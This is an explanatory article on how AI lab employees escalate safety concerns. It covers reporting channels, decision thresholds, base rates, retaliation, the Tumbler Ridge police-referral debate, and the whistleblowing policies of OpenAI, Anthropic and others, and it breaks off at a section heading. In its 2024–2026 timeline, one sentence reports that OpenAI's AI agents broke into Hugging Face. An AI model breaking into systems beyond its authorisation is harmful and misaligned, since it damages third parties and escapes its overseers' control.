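# How AI lab employees raise safety concerns: channels, credibility and the cost of raising alarms

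## What escalation is and who takes part in it

Escalation at a frontier lab means taking a safety concern to someone with more authority after ordinary discussion has not settled it. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and a few others. Their employees test each new model for dangerous abilities and build its safeguards, so they often notice a problem well before anyone outside could.

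In a hypothetical case, an engineer rereads the logs of a test four days before a launch. The test measures whether the new model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The test software cut off every answer at a fixed length, and the grader counted the unfinished answers as failures. The case for launching relies on the model's low score, which may be a result of the cut-off. A rerun would take a week. When she tells her manager, he replies that two other tests gave similar results and that the launch will go ahead. The engineer suspects that those tests used the same software, so she writes to the head of safety.

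In this example, the employee who raises the concern is the reporter, and the head of safety, who must judge it and act on it, is the recipient. In other cases the recipient is an executive, a board committee or a regulator. The reporter knows this one test very well. She also knows how sure she is, which nobody else can observe. She does not know what outside testers found or which safeguards another team added last week. The recipient knows these things, but has perhaps an hour for the question and cannot easily tell a sound finding from a misread log. Neither of them wants to release a model that helps people make weapons, but their other interests differ somewhat. A week's delay costs the recipient money and leads to an awkward conversation with the chief executive, while the reporter loses some of her standing if her warning turns out to be wrong. Each can also suspect the other of a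 hidden motive, such as a general wish to slow the company down or a bonus tied to the launch date.

### The forms a concern can take

The exchange between the engineer and her manager is ordinary technical disagreement. Research staff argue about test design all the time, both sides can see the same logs, and either can give way without losing much. Her message to the head of safety is an escalation because she is asking a third person to overrule someone. She can do this without accusing anyone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, lists "employee escalation" among the routine ways of detecting a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints.

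An escalation can also concern a company's whole direction. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, suggested to its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "pivot to safety" and put more of its resources into safeguards. Kokotajlo told a newspaper that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

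In a formal misconduct report, by contrast, an employee alleges that someone broke a rule. The rule may be a statute, a company policy or part of the company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The engineer would have grounds for such a report if her manager had known of the cut-off and left it out of the launch papers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows any employee to report a suspected violation and commits the company to investigating reports and correcting any violations it substantiates. An engineer who files a misconduct report mainly to get a test rerun may set off an inquiry into her manager that ends well after the launch.

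Disclosure to an authority means reporting a concern to a regulator, prosecutor or legislator outside the company. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer from punishing the person who made it. Protection depends on the statute, the subject and the recipient, so it covers some internal reports and not all external ones.

A public warning reaches everyone at once, and it often comes with a resignation. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team working on long-term dangers from AI, left the company and wrote online that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported the response from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said they would accept delays to releases if the company had not yet reached its safety bar. Readers could not check either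 statement against the company's files. An employee who resigns to go public can speak somewhat more freely, within the limits of any exit agreement, but can no longer see whether anyone fixes the problem.

People tend to move through these forms in order. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* draws on a journalist's long experience with whistleblowers, the everyday word for people who take a concern beyond ordinary discussion. Most of them had raised the matter informally, generally more than once, and almost all had then tried an official channel before they approached the press or legislators. But employees whose managers fixed the problem early had no reason to contact a journalist, so we can infer little from this pattern about how often the early steps succeed.

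### What insiders can see

Outsiders can examine a model once a company releases it, but release comes late. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, cites more than two dozen sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These unreleased models can do harm from inside the company, since staff already use them for research and engineering. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed with the general point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

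Many of the labs' safety promises are also voluntary, and employees may be the only people who can tell whether a company ran the tests it promised. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind based an open letter on this argument in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have only weak duties to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society, which leaves employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

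The advantage is limited because an engineer who sees one test may not know what other teams have found. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of test results and of the advice given to the leadership, but the company reserves the right to withhold highly sensitive information. Outsiders are also gaining access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators access to materials including source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of models in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These evaluators work on questions agreed in advance, whereas an employee can come across a fault that nobody thought to look for.

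### How an AI danger differs from a fraud

An AI engineer who raises a safety concern is usually predicting a harm, such as someone using a model to build a weapon, that hasn't happened and may never happen. If the company acts on the warning, it may never learn what would have happened otherwise. An accountant who reports fraud has firmer evidence because the fraud has already happened, an auditor can pull the invoice, and a statute defines the offence.

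The labs' own rules leave a good deal to judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An employee who thinks a model has crossed the threshold, when the company has decided it hasn't, may therefore be unable to show that anyone broke a rule. The company's documents also differ on how much harm counts. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so it would include a $5 billion cyberattack that falls far short of the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition.

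Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of law, but the dangers that the signatories of the 2024 letter feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). A bill in the US Senate, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Drafting such a law is not simple. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law framed around public health might cover certain catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover others, such as risks from AI's ability to persuade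 people.

Experts also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 70 percent. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed people with such fears as "doomers" with an "extremely distorted view of reality". Lab staff are divided too. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Someone who receives a warning therefore cannot settle whether it is right by asking what experts think. The same flawed test will also look worse to an engineer who already expects catastrophe than to one who thinks it unlikely, though both may be honest.

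Safety concerns differ from fraud complaints in degree, because they too can involve facts that are easy to check. Anyone with the logs can check in an afternoon whether the software cut off the answers, or whether the company ran a test that its framework requires. It takes forecasting to say what the model would have scored otherwise, and what people would have done with that score.

### Who decides inside a lab

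A concern generally goes through the same levels of the organization as the decision to launch. The research lead who runs the project is responsible for its schedule and usually hears of problems first. A safety team runs or checks the tests for dangerous abilities. An internal advisory group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the process.

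OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a detailed version of this arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

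Even if an engineer persuades the entire advisory group, the group can therefore only advise, because only the leadership and the board can stop the launch. This design has some merit, since it leaves one identifiable person responsible and prevents a committee from blocking a product by inaction. Its weakness is that the person who weighs the warning is also accountable for revenue.

Anthropic has divided the work somewhat differently. An earlier edition of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer to help carry it out. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 added a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both approve when Anthropic goes ahead partly on grounds of marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The Trust is a body of trustees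 that elects some of the directors. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of the company's risk reports.

These arrangements change quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026. If the machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is accurate, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, that same month and moved the team's duties to other groups. An employee who learned a year ago where to send a concern may need to ask again.

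### Credibility, false alarms and retaliation

A warning's credibility is how likely the recipient thinks it is to be right, given who sent it and how it is worded. Because credibility depends on the recipient's beliefs, it can be high or low whether or not the warning is correct.

How often warnings are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases someone might report that involve a serious problem. In an invented example, engineers find 100 test flaws like the one above, and 5 of them hide a real danger. The engineers raise the alarm in 4 of those 5 cases and in 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Recipients get 23 warnings, of which 4, or about one in six, are right. The engineers judge 80 percent of cases correctly in both groups, but most of their warnings are wrong because real dangers are rare. A lab's true base rate is hard to establish, in part because unnoticed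 problems aren't counted.

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that did not exist. If the rerun shows that the model can help a beginner make a weapon, and the company adds a safeguard in time, the warning was right even though nothing happened. To outsiders, this looks like a false alarm because both cases involve a warning, a delay and no disaster.

Retaliation is harm done to a reporter because of the report, from dismissal to quiet exclusion from interesting work. Disputes tend to be about whether the report caused the harm. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. The expectation of harm can also silence people. Kokotajlo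 explained in Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) that several OpenAI employees endorsed the 2024 letter only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

### How the matter came to public notice, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of safety-minded staff, including theirs. The open letter followed in June, and OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law that September, after late amendments had narrowed its employee protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry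 out tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, one of several such exits noted in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the employees called a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI over its safety culture, and on 24 November Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' newest models could be safely released.

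## Deciding whether a concern is strong enough to raise

An engineer who finds a fault in a test rarely knows whether the model is dangerous. She may put the chance at 3 percent or at 30, and she has to decide whether that is high enough to tell the head of safety. Signal detection theory treats this decision as setting a threshold for reporting, which is separate from skill at telling a signal from noise. If she lowers her threshold without getting better at spotting flaws, she will catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms.

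### The threshold rule

Where the threshold should lie depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the company will heed the engineer's warning and delay the launch. If the danger is real, the delay averts a loss worth B, after subtracting the cost of the delay itself. If there is no danger, the delay costs C and achieves nothing. Silence leaves things as they were. When the probability of a real danger is p, a warning gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worth raising when

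pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides and dividing by B + C gives the rule:

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a needless delay costs $10 million (C) and averting a disaster saves $990 million (B). B is 99 times C, so the threshold is 1 percent. Out of 100 warnings that each have a 1 percent chance of being right, on average 99 would be false alarms, costing $990 million in total, and one would be right, saving the same amount. Even a careful reporter who warns exactly at the threshold will therefore be wrong 99 times in 100, on average. Her overall record will be better, because some of her concerns will be well above the threshold.

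Companies also ignore some warnings. If they do so at random, the threshold stays the same, because an ignored warning neither averts a loss nor delays a launch. The threshold rises if warning itself takes staff time or damages the reporter's career. If those harms are valued at k per warning and the company heeds a warning with probability h, the threshold becomes (C + k/h) / (B + C). If a report takes $100,000 of staff time and the company heeds one report in ten, the threshold in the example rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. The formula leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to the reporter's next warning.

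One objection to the rule is that it can justify any warning if B is set high enough. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a delay, the threshold for p is about one in a million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-ten-thousand danger by reading a log, so an employee who reasoned this way could object to every launch. The rule is more useful when p is based on firmer evidence, such as how often similar faults have mattered before.

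### How often warnings are right

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to turn such a record into a probability. In symbols,

P(flaw | warning) = P(warning | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(warning),

where the vertical bar means "given". P(flaw) is the base rate. Suppose that 2 percent of launches have a serious flaw, that employees notice 80 percent of these flaws, and that they wrongly flag 10 percent of sound launches. These figures are invented, but they give the following counts for 1,000 launches.

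| | Employees warn | Employees stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound launch | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings, or about 14 percent, are correct. If B is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 percent and the company should still heed all 114, because it would save about $15.8 billion at a cost of $980 million. Employees are also right to stay silent about the 886 launches that nobody flags, because only about 0.5 percent of those have a serious flaw. If B were only four times C, the threshold would be 20 percent, and the company should heed none of the warnings without further evidence.

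The share of warnings that turn out to be right depends heavily on how often launches have serious flaws. If 0.2 percent of launches do, fewer than 2 percent of the same employees' warnings will be right, but if 10 percent do, almost half will be. An executive and an engineer may therefore disagree about how trustworthy warnings are because they disagree about how often launches go wrong.

### What a second check adds

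Suppose a second reviewer examines the 114 flagged launches. She catches flaws and raises false alarms at the same rates as the first reviewer, and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. She will flag about 13 of the 16 launches that have a serious flaw and about 10 of the 98 that don't. About 57 percent of the launches flagged by both reviewers have a serious flaw, compared with 14 percent of all those flagged by the first.

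The arithmetic is easier with odds. Before anyone looks, the odds of a serious flaw are 1 to 49. A warning is eight times as likely when there is a flaw as when there isn't (80 percent versus 10 percent), so it raises the odds to 8 to 49. A second independent warning multiplies them by eight again, to 64 to 49.

If the second reviewer finds nothing wrong, the probability falls to about 3.5 percent. That is still above a 1 percent threshold, so one reassuring check is not always enough reason to drop the concern. A company that acted only when both reviewers reported a flaw would miss about 7 of the 20 real flaws, compared with 4 if it acted on the first warning.

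These gains depend on the two checks being independent. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first reviewer's false alarms, perhaps because both read the same faulty log, only about 21 percent of confirmed warnings are right. Likewise, the two other tests the engineer's manager cited are weak evidence of safety if they ran on the same faulty software. The engineer would learn more from one test on different software.

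### Why people who agree on the evidence can disagree about acting

Suppose the engineer and the head of safety agree that there is a 3 percent chance of a serious flaw. The engineer thinks missing a flaw would be 99 times as bad as a delay, so her threshold for waiting is 1 percent and she wants to wait. The head of safety knows that a rival will release a similar model next week and that a large customer may leave, so he thinks missing a flaw would be only 19 times as bad. His threshold is 5 percent, and he wants to launch. More evidence will make them agree on whether to launch only if it moves the probability above 5 percent or below 1 percent. Until then, comparing their estimates of the two losses would help more than arguing about the logs.

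Deadlines change how strong a concern must be to justify raising it, because they change how much disruption checking it would cause. Two months before a launch, a week-long rerun can go on alongside other work, but four days before, it means postponing the launch. An engineer therefore has reason to speak early, even if her evidence is weaker then.

It also matters who would suffer the harm. If the company would bear a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest, a company that considered only its own interests would count B as 9.9 times C. Its threshold would be about 9 percent, although the right threshold for society is 1 percent. Employees can make the opposite mistake. Someone who loses nothing from a delay may treat C as zero and think any chance of danger is enough, though an employee with valuable shares may give C too much weight.

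### The debate at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI employees disagreed about whether to alert Canadian police to a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees took part in the discussion, and management decided against contacting the police, according to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some of the staff saw a possible real-world threat, while others doubted that the messages met the legal and internal standards for involving the police (Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*). OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them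 after the shootings (Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*).

These employees were worried about a user and the engineer is worried about a test, but both decisions depend on a threshold. OpenAI's stated threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told Canada's AI minister in a letter that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see then. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it now.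 Global News asked when OpenAI had changed the criteria and got no answer.

OpenAI's internal debate included the harm that false alarms could cause. A later Journal report, relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff used about ten cases to work out when to call the police. The investigators wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 OpenAI typically made in a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families. Futurism reported outside critics' objections to sending armed police into a mental health crisis, and asked how OpenAI would deal with people who make threats in someone else's name to have that person's home raided. After the shooting, experts urged caution about new reporting laws,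 according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

The killings alone do not prove the June decision was unreasonable. OpenAI staff also debated a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting his teachers and classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Leaders did not report him either, and Mint says employees know of no violence by him since. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many users with similar chats went on to attack someone.

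Even so, a small probability of an attack could have justified a call. Suppose that preventing a mass shooting is worth 999 mistaken police visits. A call is then justified above a probability of 0.1 percent if it would certainly prevent the attack, and above about 1 percent if it would do so one time in ten. These figures are invented, but a standard of "imminent and credible" risk seems to require a much higher probability than either.

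The police also had information that OpenAI probably lacked. Financial Express reported that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. The chats and the police records together would have been stronger evidence than either alone. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for raising a concern when the recipient may have relevant information that the sender lacks. It is uncertain whether the police would have acted on a referral, or whether acting would have prevented the attack eight months later.

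Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff themselves decided against a referral. Lawsuits covered in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for not warning the police. Internal records might settle who is right, but The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy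 order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that at the end of October OpenAI was challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting.

OpenAI now appears to use a much lower threshold for referrals to law enforcement. It says it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). Some of the increase may come from user growth or better detection. The Logic reports that Canada's AI minister also asked the company to re-examine cases it had flagged, and that he said Altman had told him this was already under way. If the new threshold is low, most of the additional referrals will probably concern people who would never have attacked anyone.

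### Why a question needs less evidence than a request to stop

An employee can often do something cheaper than asking for a halt. She can ask the person who built the test whether the cut-off was deliberate, or request a rerun. Suppose that halting a sound launch costs $10 million and that halting a flawed one saves $90 million, which makes the threshold for a halt 10 percent. A further test costs $100,000, detects 80 percent of serious flaws and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound launches. The company will halt only if the test finds a problem. In millions of dollars, the expected gain from testing is

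0.8 × 90p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) − 0.1.

This is positive when p is above about 1.5 percent, so the engineer can reasonably ask for the test on much weaker evidence than she would need to ask for a halt. By the same figures, when p is above about 33 percent, an immediate halt is better on average than waiting for the test, because the test would miss a fifth of the real flaws. Between about 1.5 and 33 percent, the company should test first.

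The calculation assumes that the result arrives before the launch. If a rerun takes a week and the launch is four days away, asking for the rerun means asking for a delay. The engineer could still ask a colleague to regrade some of the answers by hand that afternoon.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar sequence for potentially violent users. Automated systems flag an account, and a trained reviewer then reads the conversation in context. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it in more depth using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police only when it finds an imminent and credible risk. Each step takes more effort from the company, affects the user more, and needs stronger evidence than the one before. In any such sequence, people may mistake completing an easy step for getting an answer, even though asking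 a question that nobody replies to doesn't change how likely the concern is to be justified.

### What to gather first

The engineer should first state what she observed, separately from what she concludes. Suppose the software cut off 70 of 200 answers and the grader marked all 70 as failures. The head of safety may accept that count but doubt her inference that the model is more capable than its score suggests. She should note which versions of the model and test software she examined so that someone else can repeat the check. She should use only records she is entitled to open and leave them on the company's systems, since OpenAI has dismissed safety staff it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

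She then needs to find the rule or commitment at stake, such as a line in the safety framework that makes the launch depend on this test, and read its exact wording. The OpenAI staff who discussed the Tumbler Ridge user disagreed partly about whether the messages met a written standard. An employee in that position can say which parts of the standard the evidence meets and which it does not. If she thinks the standard itself is too strict, she should argue that separately, because the recipient may have no power to change it. Where no rule applies, she can still describe the harm she fears.

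Alternative explanations deserve as much work as the concern itself. The 70 answers may have gone wrong before the software cut them off, or another team may have found the fault and rerun the test last week. For each explanation, the engineer can ask how likely she would be to see the same logs if it were true. She can learn little about the model's ability from the cut-off alone, because it would look the same for a capable model and a weak one. She could learn more by reading the text before the cut-off in 20 of the unfinished answers with a colleague who knows biology. She could also ask the other team whether it has rerun the test.

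Before reading the 20 answers, she should write down what result would change her mind. She might decide to ask for a delay if 15 were correct up to the point where they stopped, and to drop the matter if 18 already contained an error. Fixing these numbers in advance makes it harder for her to read an unclear result as support for what she already believed. It also gives the head of safety a quick way to test her concern.

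Employees can spend too long gathering evidence, especially if they are nervous and treat each new check as another reason to wait. Another check is worth making only if its result could change what the employee does and will arrive in time for her to act on it. If she already thinks the probability of a real problem is well above her threshold for reporting, and nothing she could finish before the launch would bring it below, she should report what she has.

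## Choosing an internal channel and making the report

An employee usually raises a concern first with her manager or research lead. He reads the message himself and can often settle the matter the same day, because he knows the test and controls the schedule. He also knows who sent the message, and nobody else investigates unless he asks them to. OpenAI expects its managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly, but it sets no deadline for replying. The main weakness of this route is that the manager may be judging his own work, for example if his team wrote the faulty test software.

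A safety team or advisory group can judge a technical claim better. Its members can read the logs, repeat the check and recommend a delay. The reporter can hardly stay anonymous, because they will need her help and a message full of log entries and version numbers tends to show who wrote it. OpenAI's rules do not require its Safety Advisory Group to answer the employee. But the group makes its recommendation before a launch, so an employee who knows when it meets knows her deadline for raising a concern.

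The compliance department checks that the company follows the law and its own rules, and the legal department looks after the company's legal interests. Either can open a case and decide who investigates it. Their staff are unlikely to know whether 70 cut-off answers matter, so they have to ask specialists, any of whom may guess who made the report. OpenAI promises to respond by set deadlines at this stage, but only to reports of misconduct.

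An anonymous hotline is a phone line or website that takes reports without revealing the sender's name. An outside firm often supplies it, but someone inside the company still reads the reports. At OpenAI the compliance team reads them, so an employee who distrusts that team can hide her name but can't keep the team from seeing her report. The better systems let her log back in to answer questions anonymously.

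Anonymity offers little protection in a small team. Suppose eight people can open the logs, but three were on leave that week and two have never worked on this test. That leaves three people, and if one of them asked the manager about the cut-off on Monday, he will think of her first. So an employee who wants to stay anonymous has to decide that before she mentions the problem to anyone. Even looking up the rules may leave a trace. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, cites a former insider who said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. Anonymity can also hurt an employee later, because it is harder to show that the company punished her for a report if officially nobody knew she had made it.

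A board committee has the most authority but knows the least about daily work. Its members usually read a summary written by someone else, and they investigate by questioning management or hiring outside lawyers. OpenAI's compliance team may take a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the company doesn't describe a way for employees to go to the committee directly or promise them a reply from it. Several people have usually handled a report by the time it reaches a board committee, and the reporter's anonymity depends on all of them.

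### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) issued a revised *Raising Concerns Policy* on 12 January 2026. The nonprofit AIWI called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy from any frontier AI company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). The policy is 13 pages long, up from 3 in the 2024 version, and applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI.

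The policy separates AI safety concerns from misconduct. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology might harm its customers, other people or society at large. It can be about a model that behaves unsafely, weak safeguards, gaps in launch processes or a failure to follow the *Preparedness Framework*. Nobody needs to have broken a rule, so the engineer's faulty test would qualify. Misconduct means a breach of law or company policy, including intentional violations of AI policies, or a health and safety risk in the workplace. A missed test could be a safety concern if the team overlooked it and misconduct if someone skipped it on purpose. An employee often can't tell which it was, and OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently.

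OpenAI asks employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, and to escalate any that discussion doesn't address. It does not require this order, and employees may go to the compliance team or its hotline, the Integrity Line, "at any time". OpenAI also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether it rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair for close judgements, but an engineer several levels below the decision may not know how it was debated. The sensible response is to ask who decided and what they knew about the test.

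OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Reporters are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, unless they know the report is false. The policy defines retaliation as any adverse action that is taken because someone used it or is intended to discourage people from raising concerns. Examples include dismissal, demotion, reducing someone's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

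This exclusion is reasonable because, without it, an employee who expected a bad review could file a report and claim that any later criticism was punishment. But a manager can also use a bad review to punish someone, and the policy does not explain how an investigator should tell honest criticism from retaliation. Reviews from before the report are probably the best evidence. If they praised the same work that a later review condemns, the manager needs to explain the change. An employee also can't assume that she could enforce OpenAI's promise in court. AIWI points out that most US technology companies employ people at will, which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that an internal policy generally creates no enforceable rights unless it expressly does so.

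OpenAI employees can report misconduct to their manager, compliance, human resources, legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line. For safety concerns, the company's policy lists only ordinary business discussions, compliance and the Integrity Line. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024 and keeps it open around the clock (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it cannot see the technical data that would identify an anonymous caller, and that it can send the caller questions through the line. It shares reports with a limited number of people who need to know. Outside the European Union, however, OpenAI does not promise in the policy to ask for a reporter's consent before revealing her identity.

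OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, and updates the reporter within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and other staff who need to know, and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them for reporting.

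OpenAI reviews safety concerns but says the review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team and technical specialists check whether the right people are making the relevant decision with enough information. They may conclude that those people have already considered the matter, or take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline.

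This review suits a dispute over judgement, since compliance staff shouldn't overrule biologists on biology. It is less suitable four days before a launch. The engineer wants to know whether the test result is valid, but the reviewers consider the narrower question of whether the decision-makers had enough information. If the people approving the launch don't know about the cut-off, she can connect her concern to that question by saying so in her report. The reviewers can then act without settling the biology.

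Under the policy, a reporter also commits misconduct by leaking to the media, taking documents outside the company's systems without legal protection, or setting up unauthorised communication channels. As the policy states, however, a reporter does not need the company's permission to contact a regulator.

### What other labs have published

Late in 2025 OpenAI was the only large AI developer with a public whistleblowing policy, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Anthropic published one that December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. An outside supplier, NAVEX, runs the anonymous reporting system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then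 Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She is the chief executive's sister, so an employee with a complaint about him may want to report to someone less close to him.

Anthropic also describes an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An employee there needs to choose a channel by subject. The engineer could post in the forum to suggest changing the test software, but should use the anonymous noncompliance line if the company is about to launch without a test the policy requires. A danger that involves no broken commitment fits that line poorly, though at OpenAI it would fall within the ordinary definition of a safety concern.

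Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Employees use the channels in Google's code of conduct, which also forbids retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. It gave Google fairly high marks for its policy, largely because of the company's answers to a survey, which outsiders cannot check against the internal documents. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, so an employee there may know where to send a report but not who can act on it.

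Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the public cannot access it. In mid-2026 the company told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing separate rules for AI risks. Employees could report breaches of its safety framework and dangers from catastrophic risk, anonymously if they chose. All reports would eventually go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The warnings would reach people who understand them, but the chief AI officer might also be responsible for the model in question.

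xAI has no public policy either. It has said its employees have protections that let them tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", which is much narrower than what an employee might want to raise internally. In survey answers from 2025 that the Future of Life Institute published, xAI said its policy allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. A reporter there would need to ask how the channel works before relying on it, and asking could itself identify her.

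### What California requires of an internal channel

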